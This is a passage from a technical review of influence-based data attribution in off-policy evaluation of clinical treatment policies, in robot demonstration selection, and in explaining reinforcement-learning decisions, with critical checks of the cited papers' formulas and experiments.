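The deletion also changes the value of earlier records that lead to the neighbourhood of $j$. Let $k$ be one of them, and let $N'_k$ be the number of records in the average for its next state. The value of that next state changes by

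$$d_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\hat q'_k - y_j}{N'_k-1} & \text{if } N'_k > 1,\\[2ex] -\hat q'_k & \text{if } N'_k = 1.\end{cases}$$

This has the same effect on earlier estimates as changing the reward of record $k$ by $\gamma d_k$. Since the method only averages and adds, every estimate is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards, $\hat q_i = \sum_k \Phi_{ik}\,r_k$. The weight $\Phi_{ik}$ is the discounted number of times that paths starting from $i$ are expected to use record $k$. Adding the two routes gives the influence of $j$ on the value at $i$:

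$$I_{i,j} = \mathbb{1}[j\text{ near }i]\,\frac{\hat q_i - y_j}{N_i-1} + \gamma\sum_{k}\Phi_{ik}\,d_k.$$

The sum covers only the records that lead to the neighbourhood of $j$. In the chain, the removed record is not a neighbour of A, so the direct term is zero. The record of A leads to B and has a weight of 1 in A's value, so the second term is 0.9 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.45.

The published formula for the case with a single neighbour is missing a minus sign, although the value drops to zero according to the accompanying text. If B had only one record, with a reward of 1, removing it would lower A's value by 0.9, but the printed formula gives an increase of 0.9.

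Gottesman and colleagues calculate the influence on the whole estimate by averaging $I_{i,j}$ over the first steps of the recorded stays, using only those where the doctor did what the policy recommends. With 6,863 transitions and at most 346 first steps, this requires fewer than 2.4 million scores. Fitting the value estimates takes on the order of 47 million operations in each round, so the influence scores add little to the total computation.

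### When the formula is not exact

The scores that Gottesman and colleagues present as exact are exact only if no path returns to the neighbourhood of the removed record $j$. The weights $\Phi$ are computed from the full log, and if a path can leave that neighbourhood and return, removing $j$ also changes some of those weights.

In the earlier log of three patients who all got fluids, removing one who recovered by the next check lowers the estimated value of the low-pressure state by 0.114. The formula gives a drop of 0.104 rather than 0.114 because the third patient's first hour leads directly back to low pressure.

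It is hard to say how much this matters in the hospital data. Each patient's description includes running totals of the treatments given, so a treated patient doesn't easily return to an earlier state. But a patient who gets no treatment may stay in nearly the same state for hours. An analyst can check the few most influential records by removing them and rerunning the evaluation.

### The linear version

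Instead of averaging over neighbours, an analyst can estimate the value as a weighted sum of $D$ features, $\hat q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)^\top\mathbf{w}$. Let $\Psi$ hold the features of every recorded state and action, one record per row, and $\Psi_\pi$ those of the next states with the policy's actions. Fitted Q-evaluation then settles at

$$\mathbf{w} = C^{-1}\Psi^\top\mathbf{r}, \qquad C = \Psi^\top\Psi - \gamma\,\Psi^\top\Psi_\pi.$$

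The definitions in the paper's main text apply the discount twice, but the derivation in its appendix correctly applies it once. If A and B each have a feature of their own, the formula above gives A its correct value of 0.45, while applying the discount twice would give 0.405.

Write $\psi_j$ for the features of record $j$ and $\psi_{\pi,j}$ for those of its next state. Removing the record changes $C$ by two matrices, each the product of two vectors: $-\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ and $+\gamma\,\psi_j\psi_{\pi,j}^\top$. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse after a change of this kind, so the analyst can apply it twice instead of inverting a new matrix:

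$$B_j = C^{-1} + \frac{C^{-1}\psi_j\psi_j^\top C^{-1}}{1-\psi_j^\top C^{-1}\psi_j},$$

$$C_{-j}^{-1} = B_j - \frac{\gamma\,B_j\psi_j\psi_{\pi,j}^\top B_j}{1+\gamma\,\psi_{\pi,j}^\top B_j\psi_j}.$$

The new weights, $\mathbf{w}_{-j} = C_{-j}^{-1}(\Psi^\top\mathbf{r} - r_j\psi_j)$, are exactly those that refitting without record $j$ would produce, even if paths return to earlier states. When the discount is zero, the method reduces to ordinary least squares, and the first denominator is one minus the record's leverage.

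Gottesman and colleagues estimate that scoring all $N$ records takes at most on the order of $ND^3$ operations, compared with $ND^2$ for the original fit. Their bound allows for multiplying full matrices, but the two updates need only matrix-vector products, so an efficient program can score every record in about $ND^2$ operations as well.

In this version, removing a record changes the shared weights and therefore the estimated value of every state. The analyst can still rank the records but can no longer see which neighbours an estimate depends on.

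### Influence under importance sampling

Importance sampling uses whole trajectories, so its influence scores apply to patients instead of single hours. Taking one number out of an average of $N$ numbers changes the average by a simple amount, which gives

$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_j\,g_j}{N-1}.$$

In the example where six of 346 stays match the policy, a matching stay with a typical return would have an influence equal to about 16% of the estimate, almost entirely because of its weight.

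Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights, $W$, instead of by $N$. The influence is then

$$I_j = \frac{w_j}{W-w_j}\,(\hat v - g_j).$$

Lee (November 2026) shows how large the first factor can get. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* studies treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and calculates the weights of 500 patients for a policy based on a language model. One patient had two thirds of the total weight, so removing that patient would move a weighted estimate by twice the gap between the estimate and the patient's return. By a standard measure, the 500 patients carried as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones. Lee's own value estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't use these weights.

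Both influence formulas treat the doctors' action probabilities as known. But the analyst usually has to estimate them from the same log, so removing one patient would also change the other patients' weights.

### From scores to a verdict

Gottesman and colleagues decide which transitions a person should review by dividing the size of each transition's influence by the size of the estimated value. In their experiments, they flag any transition for which this ratio is above 5%.

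If no transition exceeds the threshold, they regard the estimate as apparently reliable, while warning that it could fail in many other ways.

If some transitions strongly influence the estimate, a domain expert judges whether each is representative, meaning that the treatment would usually lead to the recorded result for a patient in that condition. If the expert accepts them all, the analyst can keep some confidence in the estimate. If the expert rejects any, the analyst can reject the estimate, remove the suspect records and repeat the analysis, or restrict the conclusion to patients whose estimated values don't depend on those records.

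Sometimes a patient passes through a series of states that nobody else in the log visited. Removing any one transition breaks the path, so all the transitions in the series have high influence. The expert then needs to look at only one of them.

A flagged transition may also lead to a *dead end*, where no similar patient received the action that the policy would choose next. In that case, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the data can't support an evaluation of the policy, and no expert needs to review the record. A dead end can make a policy look better than it is. The nearest-neighbour method assigns a value of zero when it finds no neighbours. Every reward in the hospital study was zero or negative, so zero was the best possible value, as if the patient's blood pressure would never be low again.

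The dead end still shows which data are missing. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes filling such gaps with experts' judgements about actions that nobody took. Its experiments used simulated judgements, and the paper recommends collecting real ones only for a policy that has passed every check on past data.

The percentages in this procedure depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the chain, removing the rewarded record reduces A's value to zero whether B has two records or ten, so the record's influence is 100% in both cases. If the rewards at B were 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, its influence would be 33% with two records and 9% with ten. A 5% threshold can therefore be strict for one choice of rewards and lenient for another, even if both describe the same problem.

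### Four simulated cancer evaluations

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the policy's true value. They evaluated a policy that gave chemotherapy every month for 15 months and then withheld it for 15 months. The data came from simulated doctors who usually followed this policy but sometimes chose at random whether to treat that month.

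| Data | Flagged transitions | Verdict | Actual error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of patients | None | Reliable | Under 1% |
| Too few patients | A sequence that ends in a dead end | Cannot be evaluated | 38% |
| Responses vary a little | Several, all close to the expected course | An expert would accept them | 8% |
| Extreme outliers | Several that start near the expected course and then leave it | An expert would reject them | 23% |

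The verdicts match the errors in all four cases. However, Gottesman and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the possible outcomes, and no doctor took part. In the last two, they checked whether the flagged transitions followed the expected course and inferred from that what an expert would conclude. An expert would have to judge this from experience. The results show that the procedure can work but not how often it would give the wrong verdict.

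### Six transitions in intensive care

The hospital data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of about 60,000 intensive-care admissions. Gottesman and colleagues selected adults with repeated low blood pressure and used the first 48 hours of each stay. They described each patient by 29 variables. They sorted treatments into 16 actions, each pairing one of four levels of fluids with one of four levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was zero at a blood pressure of 65 mmHg or above and fell to −1 at 40. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patient states in the other half of the data.

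Only six of the 6,863 transitions had an influence above 5%. The most influential, at 29%, was the one with the sudden low reading that an intensive-care physician doubted. The patient was alert, had normal urine output and received no treatment. When Gottesman and colleagues replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the evaluation, the transition was no longer influential.

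Their data preparation probably made this reading more important. Their description of the patient used the lowest blood pressure since the last decision, so one false low value would hide any normal values around it. They also added a decision point whenever the pressure fell below 60 with no other decision within an hour. A false reading could therefore create a step at which the doctors seemed to have chosen not to treat a patient in danger.

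In another flagged transition, a patient suddenly became less conscious and their blood pressure worsened, but the log showed no treatment until the following step. The physician concluded that someone had recorded the treatment time incorrectly. After Gottesman and colleagues moved two doses of fluid one step earlier, this transition also stopped being influential. They plot the other four flagged transitions, two of which come from the same patient, but don't report a conclusion about them.

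Two of the six flagged transitions probably contained recording errors, so reviewing them was a good use of the physician's time. The evidence for the method would be stronger if the physician had also reviewed six transitions chosen at random, since hospital records contain many errors. Nobody knows the policy's true value, so the study can't show that the corrections made the estimate more accurate.

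### The same data, another estimator

A record's influence depends on how the analyst estimates the policy's value. Increasing the distance at which two patients count as neighbours gives most records more neighbours and therefore less influence. A later study of deliberate data corruption shows that changing the estimator itself can have a much larger effect.

Lobo, Singh and colleagues used influence functions in *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods* (2022) to find the changes to a log that would most distort the estimated value of a policy. Altering 3–5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and more than 100% in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must climb a hill. They also compared estimators under the same limits on corruption. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the typical error in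 two of their five simulations.

| Estimator | HIV treatment | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization, a relative of fitted Q-evaluation | 343–441% | Under 0.1% |
| Importance sampling, divided by the sum of the weights | 0–0.1% | 100% |
| Weighted doubly robust, which combines the two approaches | 140–893% | Under 0.1% |

Dividing by the sum of the weights made importance sampling almost immune in the HIV simulation but not in Mountain Car, so no estimator was safe in every setting. An analyst could run the influence analysis with two estimators and first check the records that appear influential under both.

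These are worst cases. When Lobo and colleagues made random changes of the same size, the estimates barely moved, so ordinary recording errors would probably do far less damage. In the HIV and cancer simulations, however, corrupting randomly chosen records, each in the most harmful direction, did almost as much damage as corrupting the most influential ones. Lobo and colleagues suspect that all the records had similar influence. An estimate can therefore be fragile even when no single record stands out, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a threshold.

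### Errors that no single deletion reveals

Suppose both records at B are false and each shows a reward of 1. B's estimated value is 1, and removing either record leaves it at 1. Each therefore has zero influence, although the estimate comes entirely from false data. Statisticians call this *masking*, because one outlier hides the effect of another. This could happen in a hospital log if a faulty monitor produced several similar readings or someone entered the same event twice.

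Small influences can also add up. If 50 records each raise the estimate by 1%, none reaches the 5% threshold, but removing all of them could lower it by about half. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) found that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the conclusions of prominent economics studies, even some with small standard errors. In one trial of small loans, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

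*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways to find such groups in linear regression. Adding up the effects of single deletions can miss them because of masking. The only method that passed all the tests removes the most influential record, refits the model, recalculates every influence and repeats. An analyst could do the same with fitted Q-evaluation, which would need one new fit per removed record. Even this procedure can remove the wrong record first if the false records are exact copies, since each has no influence until the other is gone.

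Some faults affect every record. In the stroke study, Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation to compare a learned policy for preventing blood clots with the doctors' own choices. The learned policy appeared better by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the reward depended on how disabled patients were three months later, which partly reflects how ill they were on arrival. Rhee trained a model to predict the outcome from information recorded before treatment and subtracted its prediction from the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the correction also removes about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which is too little to explain a fall of three-quarters.

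Deleting the 44,894 patients one at a time would not have exposed this problem, because the same flawed reward applied to all of them. Forcing irregular treatment times into a fixed schedule can cause a similar failure. In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that policies trained on such data adapted poorly to unpredictable timing, and that evaluating them on past data with the same schedule could not detect this weakness.

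## Tracing a robot's success or failure to its demonstrations

Deleting one of a robot's demonstrations changes the policy itself, whereas deleting a record in the hospital study changed only an estimate. Engineers usually train these policies to copy a demonstrator's actions, but judge them by whether the robot completes its task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. Even if every demonstration was successful, some can still make the robot worse.

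Because errors compound over an episode, a demonstration's influence on the training loss is a poor guide to its influence on success. Once the robot acts on its own, nobody has recorded the right action for the states it reaches, so the loss can't be measured there.

### From actions to outcomes

*CUPID* starts from the influence of demonstrations on single actions. Let $(s,a)$ be one step of a demonstration and $(s',a')$ one step of a rollout, in which the trained robot acted by itself. The *action influence* of the demonstrated step on the rollout step, $\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$, is the rate at which the log-probability of the robot's action $a'$ changes as the demonstrated step gets more weight in training. The ordinary influence formula gives this rate when the log-probability is its target. A positive value means that the demonstrated step makes the robot more likely to take the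 action it took in the rollout, whether or not that action was good.

The *performance influence* of a whole demonstration $\xi$ is the rate at which the policy's expected return changes as that demonstration gets more weight. The central proposition uses the policy-gradient identity to build it from action influences:

$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigg[\frac{R(\tau)}{|\xi|}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\bigg].$$

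Here $|\xi|$ is the number of steps in the demonstration, and the return $R(\tau)$ of a rollout is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. Removing $\xi$ from a dataset of $n$ demonstrations is predicted to change the expected return by $-\Psi_\pi(\xi)/n$.

An engineer would use the formula as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it a few dozen times and mark each rollout as a success or a failure.
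3. Compute the action influence of every demonstrated step on every rollout step.
4. For each demonstration, add up its action influences, counting those on failed rollouts as negative. Divide by the number of rollouts and by the length of the demonstration.
5. Remove the $k$ demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the $k$ with the highest scores from a new batch.
6. Train again.

### Two attempts with a cup

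Suppose the robot makes two attempts to put a cup on a shelf, each consisting of a reach and a grip. It grips the handle on the first attempt and succeeds, but on the second it grips the rim and drops the cup. In demonstration A, a person grips the handle. In demonstration B, a person grips the rim without dropping the cup. Both demonstrations have two steps. The table gives made-up action influences, summed over the steps of each demonstration.

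| Demonstration | Reach, successful attempt | Handle grip, successful attempt | Reach, failed attempt | Rim grip, failed attempt | Performance influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (handle) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B (rim) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |

Demonstration A's support totals 5 for the successful rollout and 3 for the failed one. The difference is 2, which becomes 1 after averaging over the two rollouts and 0.5 after dividing by the two steps. If there are 100 demonstrations, removing A should lower the expected return by 0.005. Since the return runs from −1 to 1, the success rate should fall by a quarter of a percentage point.

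The reaches cancel out because the robot reached in the same way both times. The two demonstrations differ in the grip, and B gets a negative score even though the person who recorded it did the task correctly.

### What the experiments computed

The main experiments use a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise that a network predicts, until an action remains. The probability of that action has no simple formula, so *CUPID* uses a substitute for the log-probability. The first substitute tested was the network's training loss, but the demonstrated steps it ranked as most influential rarely resembled the rollout steps in question. The squared size of the predicted noise worked better, and *CUPID* uses it in place of both the log-probability and the training loss in the influence formula. The scores are computed with TRAK, from a single trained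 policy.

The resulting numbers therefore only roughly approximate the quantity in the proposition, which also assumes that training has reached a proper minimum. Experiments are needed to show whether the numbers are useful.

### Careless demonstrations

The first experiments used RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark in which people of differing skill had recorded 300 demonstrations for each task. The team trained a policy on a random two thirds of the demonstrations when testing the effect of removing demonstrations, and on a random third when testing the effect of adding them. They scored the demonstrations using 100 rollouts, retrained on the chosen data, and measured success over 500 new rollouts for each of three random seeds.

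They compared their method with three others. DemInf needs no rollouts and keeps demonstrations that are varied as a group but whose actions are predictable from the state. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful rollouts from those in failed ones, then keeps demonstrations that look like successes. The third, the team's own similarity baseline, ranks demonstrations by how close their states are to those in successful rollouts.

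DemInf chose the best data according to RoboMimic's labels for each demonstrator's skill, but policies trained on *CUPID*'s choices did as well as or better than those trained on DemInf's. The two methods based on similar states did poorly because successful and failed rollouts in these tasks pass through much the same states.

The team also tried averaging their ranking with a quality ranking, which ranks a demonstration lower if its action influences include extreme values. This combination gave the best policies on RoboMimic. On Transport, a task that needs two coordinated arms, the resulting policy used fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations and a tenth of the usual number of parameters, yet succeeded more often than the official diffusion policy. The combination also beat selecting demonstrations directly from the skill labels in three of five comparisons.

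The gains depended on the task. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, so most demonstrations were redundant. On Square, which is harder, removing almost any demonstration, even one from the least skilled people, made the policy worse. A demonstration that ranks last may therefore still be worth keeping.

### The wrong strategy and the wrong cue

For the hardware experiments, the team recorded 120 to 160 demonstrations per task on a single robot arm. They used 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations and 25 to test each new policy.

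In the first task, the robot had to tie a rope around a cleat in a figure of eight. The demonstrations were split equally among four quality levels, and the worse ones included uneven speed and repeated attempts. *CUPID* improved the original policy's success rate by 38%, averaged over removing and adding data, and combining it with the quality score helped further.

The second task was to tuck a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations a person slid the box into place, and in 40 the person first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. The policy learned only to slide. The team then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, a change no camera could see. Sliding stopped working, and the original policy failed every time. After retraining on the data *CUPID* selected, the robot succeeded in 84–88% of trials, about as often as when the team chose the data themselves with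 full knowledge of the two strategies. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successful rollouts to learn from.

The proposition doesn't explain this result. If a policy always fails, a slight change to it leaves the return at −1, so the true performance influence of every demonstration is practically zero. The terms in the exact formula average out because the gradients of the log-probabilities have mean zero. The squared-noise substitute lacks this property, so demonstrations that resembled the failed rollouts could still get lower scores than the rest. This ranking worked here because the demonstrations least like the failures happened to show a strategy that worked. If the data had also contained a third, useless way of moving the box, it could have scored well too. Subtracting the average return, the usual way to reduce noise in a policy gradient, would have made every score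 in this task zero.

In the third task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, it could pull horizontally. If another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically or the upper book would fall. The two cases were equally common in the data, but not against the same backgrounds:

| Demonstrations | Background | Book on top | Correct pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | White | No | Horizontal |
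| 20 | White | Yes | Vertical |
| 40 | Dark | Yes | Vertical |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials (44%). *CUPID* gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the data raised success to 21 of 25 trials (84%).

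Demo-SCORE's classifier seems to have learned a misleading cue from the same rollouts. Failures happened when a second book was on top, so the classifier treated that book as a sign of failure. Filtering on this cue would remove the demonstrations that show how to deal with the book. Influence scores depend on which training steps pushed the policy towards the failed action, and those steps came from scenes without a second book.

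*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the method as a tool for both diagnosing a robot's behaviour and choosing data. The scores single out demonstrations, but a person still has to notice what those demonstrations have in common. In the bookshelf example, the team already knew about the background because they had arranged it themselves.

Quality scores helped with the rope but hurt with the box. They favour smooth, predictable demonstrations, which is useful if the robot fails because it has copied clumsy movements. With the box and the book, the smoothest demonstrations were the harmful ones. Sliding the box is simpler than picking it up, and a horizontal pull on the book varies less than a vertical one. DemInf and the combined score gave lower ratings to the more variable movements, so their policies kept sliding the box.

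### Few rollouts and greedy choices

Policy gradient estimates are noisy, especially with only 25 rollouts. *CUPID* notes that its method only needs to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes less precision than measuring each demonstration's effect. In its RoboMimic tests, the selections stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts for Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 for Transport. But *CUPID* measured stability by the average skill label of the selected data, and its own results show that these labels predict success poorly.

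A second weakness is that the method scores demonstrations one at a time but removes or adds them in bulk. Because of masking, a filter can discard 20 near-identical demonstrations that are the only ones showing how to recover from a slip. When adding data, the method may choose 20 near-copies of one excellent demonstration. The team acknowledge that ignoring interactions between demonstrations can limit the gains when $k$ is large. The method also does not determine $k$, so the engineer has to find it by training policies on data sets of several sizes.

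Scoring a full data set also takes about as much computation as training the policy. That is acceptable for a small policy that does one task, but many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a network with billions of parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers can avoid scoring data with the large model by selecting the data with a small policy and then training the large model on the selection. The team did this with π₀, a widely used vision-language-action model. The selected data improved its performance on both the rope and box tasks, so large-scale pretraining had evidently not made it robust to bad demonstrations.

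### Fifty tasks and three billion parameters

In *ATHENA* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues computed the scores on π₀ itself, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Their simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 2,500 demonstrations containing 560,500 steps. They estimate that the standard calculation would take about 8,055 hours on a graphics processor. Their method took 25.7 hours, making it 313 times as fast.

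Nearly all of the time saved comes from how Xu and colleagues shorten the gradients. Like EK-FAC, their method relies on a layer's gradient being the product of two vectors. They shorten the two vectors before multiplying them, so they never store the full gradient. This cut the gradient calculation from 8,005 hours to 23. They then approximate the matrix of shortened gradients by its strongest directions, which makes the inverse easier to compute. This cut that stage from 50 hours to 2.5.

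Another problem with having many tasks is that raw scores are not comparable across them. In an experiment with six real tasks and 120 demonstrations of each, Xu and colleagues kept the top two thirds of a single overall ranking. This retained 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. To fix this, they rank each demonstration twice, once by its influence on rollouts of its own task and once by its influence on rollouts of all the others. They convert both ranks to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them. A demonstration then needs to rank reasonably well both times, and every task keeps a fair share of its data.

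For the simulated tasks, they trained one model on all 50 and tested it in ordinary scenes and in scenes with randomized conditions:

| Demonstrations removed | Success in ordinary scenes | Success in randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% |

Training on half of the data matched training on the full set in ordinary scenes and slightly exceeded it in randomized ones. The improvements are small, though, and removing a quarter of the demonstrations gave worse results than removing half, so differences of a point or two may come from chance variation between training runs. With only 5 or 10 tasks, removing half of the data lowered performance, as it had on Square.

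The results on real robots are stronger. In 150 trials across the six tasks, a model trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and one trained on the two thirds that ATHENA selected succeeded 68% of the time. A random two thirds gave 50%, and the shortest two thirds, which Xu and colleagues used as a measure of quality, gave 47%. The choice of data therefore mattered a good deal, although the gain over using all the demonstrations was 12 more successes in 150 trials.

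Xu and colleagues also trained a newer model, π₀.₅, on the simulated data they had selected with π₀. Removing 10% of the demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.0% to 67.3% in ordinary scenes and from 25.7% to 37.8% in randomized ones. These gains are much larger than π₀'s, but much of the gain in ordinary scenes seems to come from oddly low baseline scores on a few tasks. Trained on all the data, π₀.₅ rang a bell in only 6% of ordinary scenes but in 85% of randomized ones, which should be harder. Trained on a tenth of the data, it rang the bell in 76% of ordinary scenes. The bell task and three similar ones (involving an alarm clock, a hammer and a laptop) account for more than 6 of the 10 points gained in ordinary scenes. A second training run on the full data would show whether the first had gone wrong on those tasks.

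### Doing without rollouts

ATHENA's calculation takes little compute, but it still needs rollouts of every task, which require people and time on physical robots. Two other methods replace the rollouts with a few demonstrations held back from training. They estimate which data would help the policy reproduce the actions in those demonstrations, so they again measure how well the policy copies rather than whether it succeeds at the task.

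Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, tested how much this matters. They build a *datamodel*, which predicts the result of training on any subset $D'$ of the data by adding up one score per example:

$$\hat f(D') = \sum_{z_i\in D'}\tau_i.$$

The direct way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the demonstrations, measure how well each policy does, and fit the $\tau_i$ by regression. If policies trained with a given demonstration succeed 62% of the time on average and those trained without it 60%, its score is about 2 percentage points. For MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small policies, each on about a tenth of the data.

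Like Shapley values, these scores give near-copies credit that leave-one-out effects would miss, because a random tenth of the data seldom contains both.

On four of the tasks, they compared scores fitted to the success of rollouts with scores fitted to the loss on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained on data selected by the held-out loss were only slightly less successful. In one of these tasks, picking up an object and placing it behind a wall, policies trained on the selected tenth of the data succeeded about seven times as often as those trained on all of it. The full data included a large amount of poor exploratory behaviour, so removing data could improve the policies a lot.

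The 10,000 policies took 60 to 70 hours of computing on one processor and were used for all 50 tasks. For larger models, Dass and colleagues instead differentiate through training like MAGIC, but only through the last 100 steps. Even so, scoring 300,000 trajectories from a public collection of robot data took three to four days on four processors.

In their other experiments, they looked for old data that would help a robot learn a new task from a handful of new demonstrations. On ten simulated household tasks, DataMIL averaged 37.8% success, compared with 36.4% for the best similarity-based method, and it came first on only two of the ten. On real robots the gap was much wider, 61% against 40%, averaged over four settings with 14 to 39 trials each. One of those robots was of a type that didn't appear in the old data.

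For the household tasks, doubling the weight on the moments just before a grasp improved the selection of demonstrations. This simple change makes the loss emphasize errors that are likely to ruin an attempt, so it reflects task success more closely without requiring any rollouts.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, argue against summing influence over every held-out or rollout step, as CUPID and DataMIL do. A demonstrated grasp has little to do with most steps in an episode, so including them only adds noise. They instead score each demonstrated step by its highest gradient similarity to any held-out step, without using a Hessian, and then average these scores over the demonstration. When a real robot arm had to pick up a banana, this method gave 87% success, compared with 57% for the best similarity-based method. On the same task, averaging over all held-out steps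 selected worse data and produced a less successful policy.

Lee and colleagues also found that choosing whole demonstrations worked better than choosing individual steps. Choosing steps gave them too many grasps and left out the reaching movements before them. However, 40 of the 100 training attempts with the banana had failed, and spotting failures is easier than the problem *CUPID* addresses, where every demonstration succeeds. Lee and colleagues did not run *CUPID* for comparison.

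More recent work extends these methods to new sources of data. *TUCO* (2026), for example, uses influence functions to choose which simulated demonstrations to train on alongside real ones.

A person could not easily make these choices by eye. Dass and colleagues found that the trajectories DataMIL ranked highest and lowest for their real robots usually looked alike, and often showed the same type of robot and came from the same laboratory's data. They suspect that the harmful trajectories pair familiar-looking scenes with actions that are wrong for the new task.

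## Explaining a decision by removing past experience

CUPID and similar methods help an engineer decide which demonstrations to keep. Someone investigating a single decision usually has a narrower question, such as why a car braked at a junction instead of driving on. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the answer a *contrastive explanation*. It explains why what happened, the *fact*, occurred instead of the alternative that somebody expected, the *foil*.

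The right answer depends on the foil. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason to do either.

Training data can help explain why an agent chose one action instead of another. If an agent braked but would have driven on had it been trained without a certain crash, that crash helps explain why it braked. Comparing the two agents' actions doesn't require a Hessian, and it reveals sudden switches between actions that a first-order estimate can miss.

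Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, applied the idea to text classifiers by searching for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. A small set suggests that the prediction is fragile, and anyone who can show that those examples are irrelevant or mislabelled has grounds to contest it.

### Retraining without a cluster

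For an agent trained on a fixed log, the ideal explanation would be the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the decision. But even 60 trajectories have more than 10¹⁸ subsets, far too many to test by retraining. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, therefore remove whole clusters of similar trajectories:

1. Run each trajectory through a sequence model and average the model's outputs, which turns the trajectory into one list of numbers.
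2. Group trajectories with similar numbers into clusters. The algorithm chooses how many clusters to make.
3. Combine the numbers of all the trajectories into a summary of the whole data set. Make another summary for each version of the data that lacks one cluster.
4. Train a new policy on each of these reduced data sets, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original.
5. In the state of interest, find the new policy whose action differs most from the original action. Attribute the decision to the cluster that this policy lacked. If several policies tie, choose the cluster whose removal changed the data summary least.

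Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a small grid with goals and lava (60 trajectories), the submarine game Seaquest (717 trajectories), and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner (1,000 trajectories). They cut the longer trajectories into pieces of 25 or 30 steps and ended up with 8 to 10 clusters per environment. Some clusters had an obvious meaning, such as falling into lava or refilling the submarine's oxygen.

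In one grid cell, the agent moved right. The method attributed this decision to a cluster that included a trajectory through the same cell, but also trajectories that never came near it.

The evidence from Seaquest is much weaker. In the grid, removing a cluster changed at most 14% of the agent's actions, but in Seaquest removing any of the eight clusters changed about 90% or more. Nearly every cluster would therefore seem to explain nearly every decision. Schaul and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning agents change many of their actions after even a single update, so much of this change may have little to do with the content of the missing cluster. Retraining on all the data with a different random seed would give a baseline.

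The tie-breaking rule also seems to have strongly affected the Seaquest results. The cluster whose removal changed the data summary least received 31% of the attributions, while the three whose removal changed it most received only 3–5% each. Deshmukh and colleagues found similar attributions with a second learning algorithm and took this as a sign that the method is reliable. But the data summaries don't depend on the algorithm, so the tie-breaking rule would favour the same clusters both times. Their table for the second algorithm also lists the same share of changed actions for all eight clusters, to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

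Deshmukh and colleagues then asked ten people who understood the grid to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. The options included trajectories chosen by the method, a random one and one from a different cluster. People picked one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time. When they could select every relevant trajectory, nine of the ten selected one of the method's choices in the example shown, but they selected another of its choices only about as often as a random trajectory. The researchers conclude that people often overlook what drives an agent. That conclusion depends on the attributions being correct, which the study didn't test.

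### What a reproduction confirmed

In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce these results. They obtained the original code for only part of the grid experiments and wrote the rest themselves. They also added two Atari games, Breakout and Q*bert.

| Original claim | Where it held | Where it failed or remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
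| Removing a cluster lowers the policy's estimated value | Grid, Seaquest, Breakout | HalfCheetah, Q*bert |
| Clusters correspond to recognizable behaviours | Grid | Seaquest (one behaviour of three), HalfCheetah, Breakout, Q*bert |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Grid | Not settled elsewhere |
| People can identify the influential trajectories | Nowhere | Grid (similar results, but too few people) |

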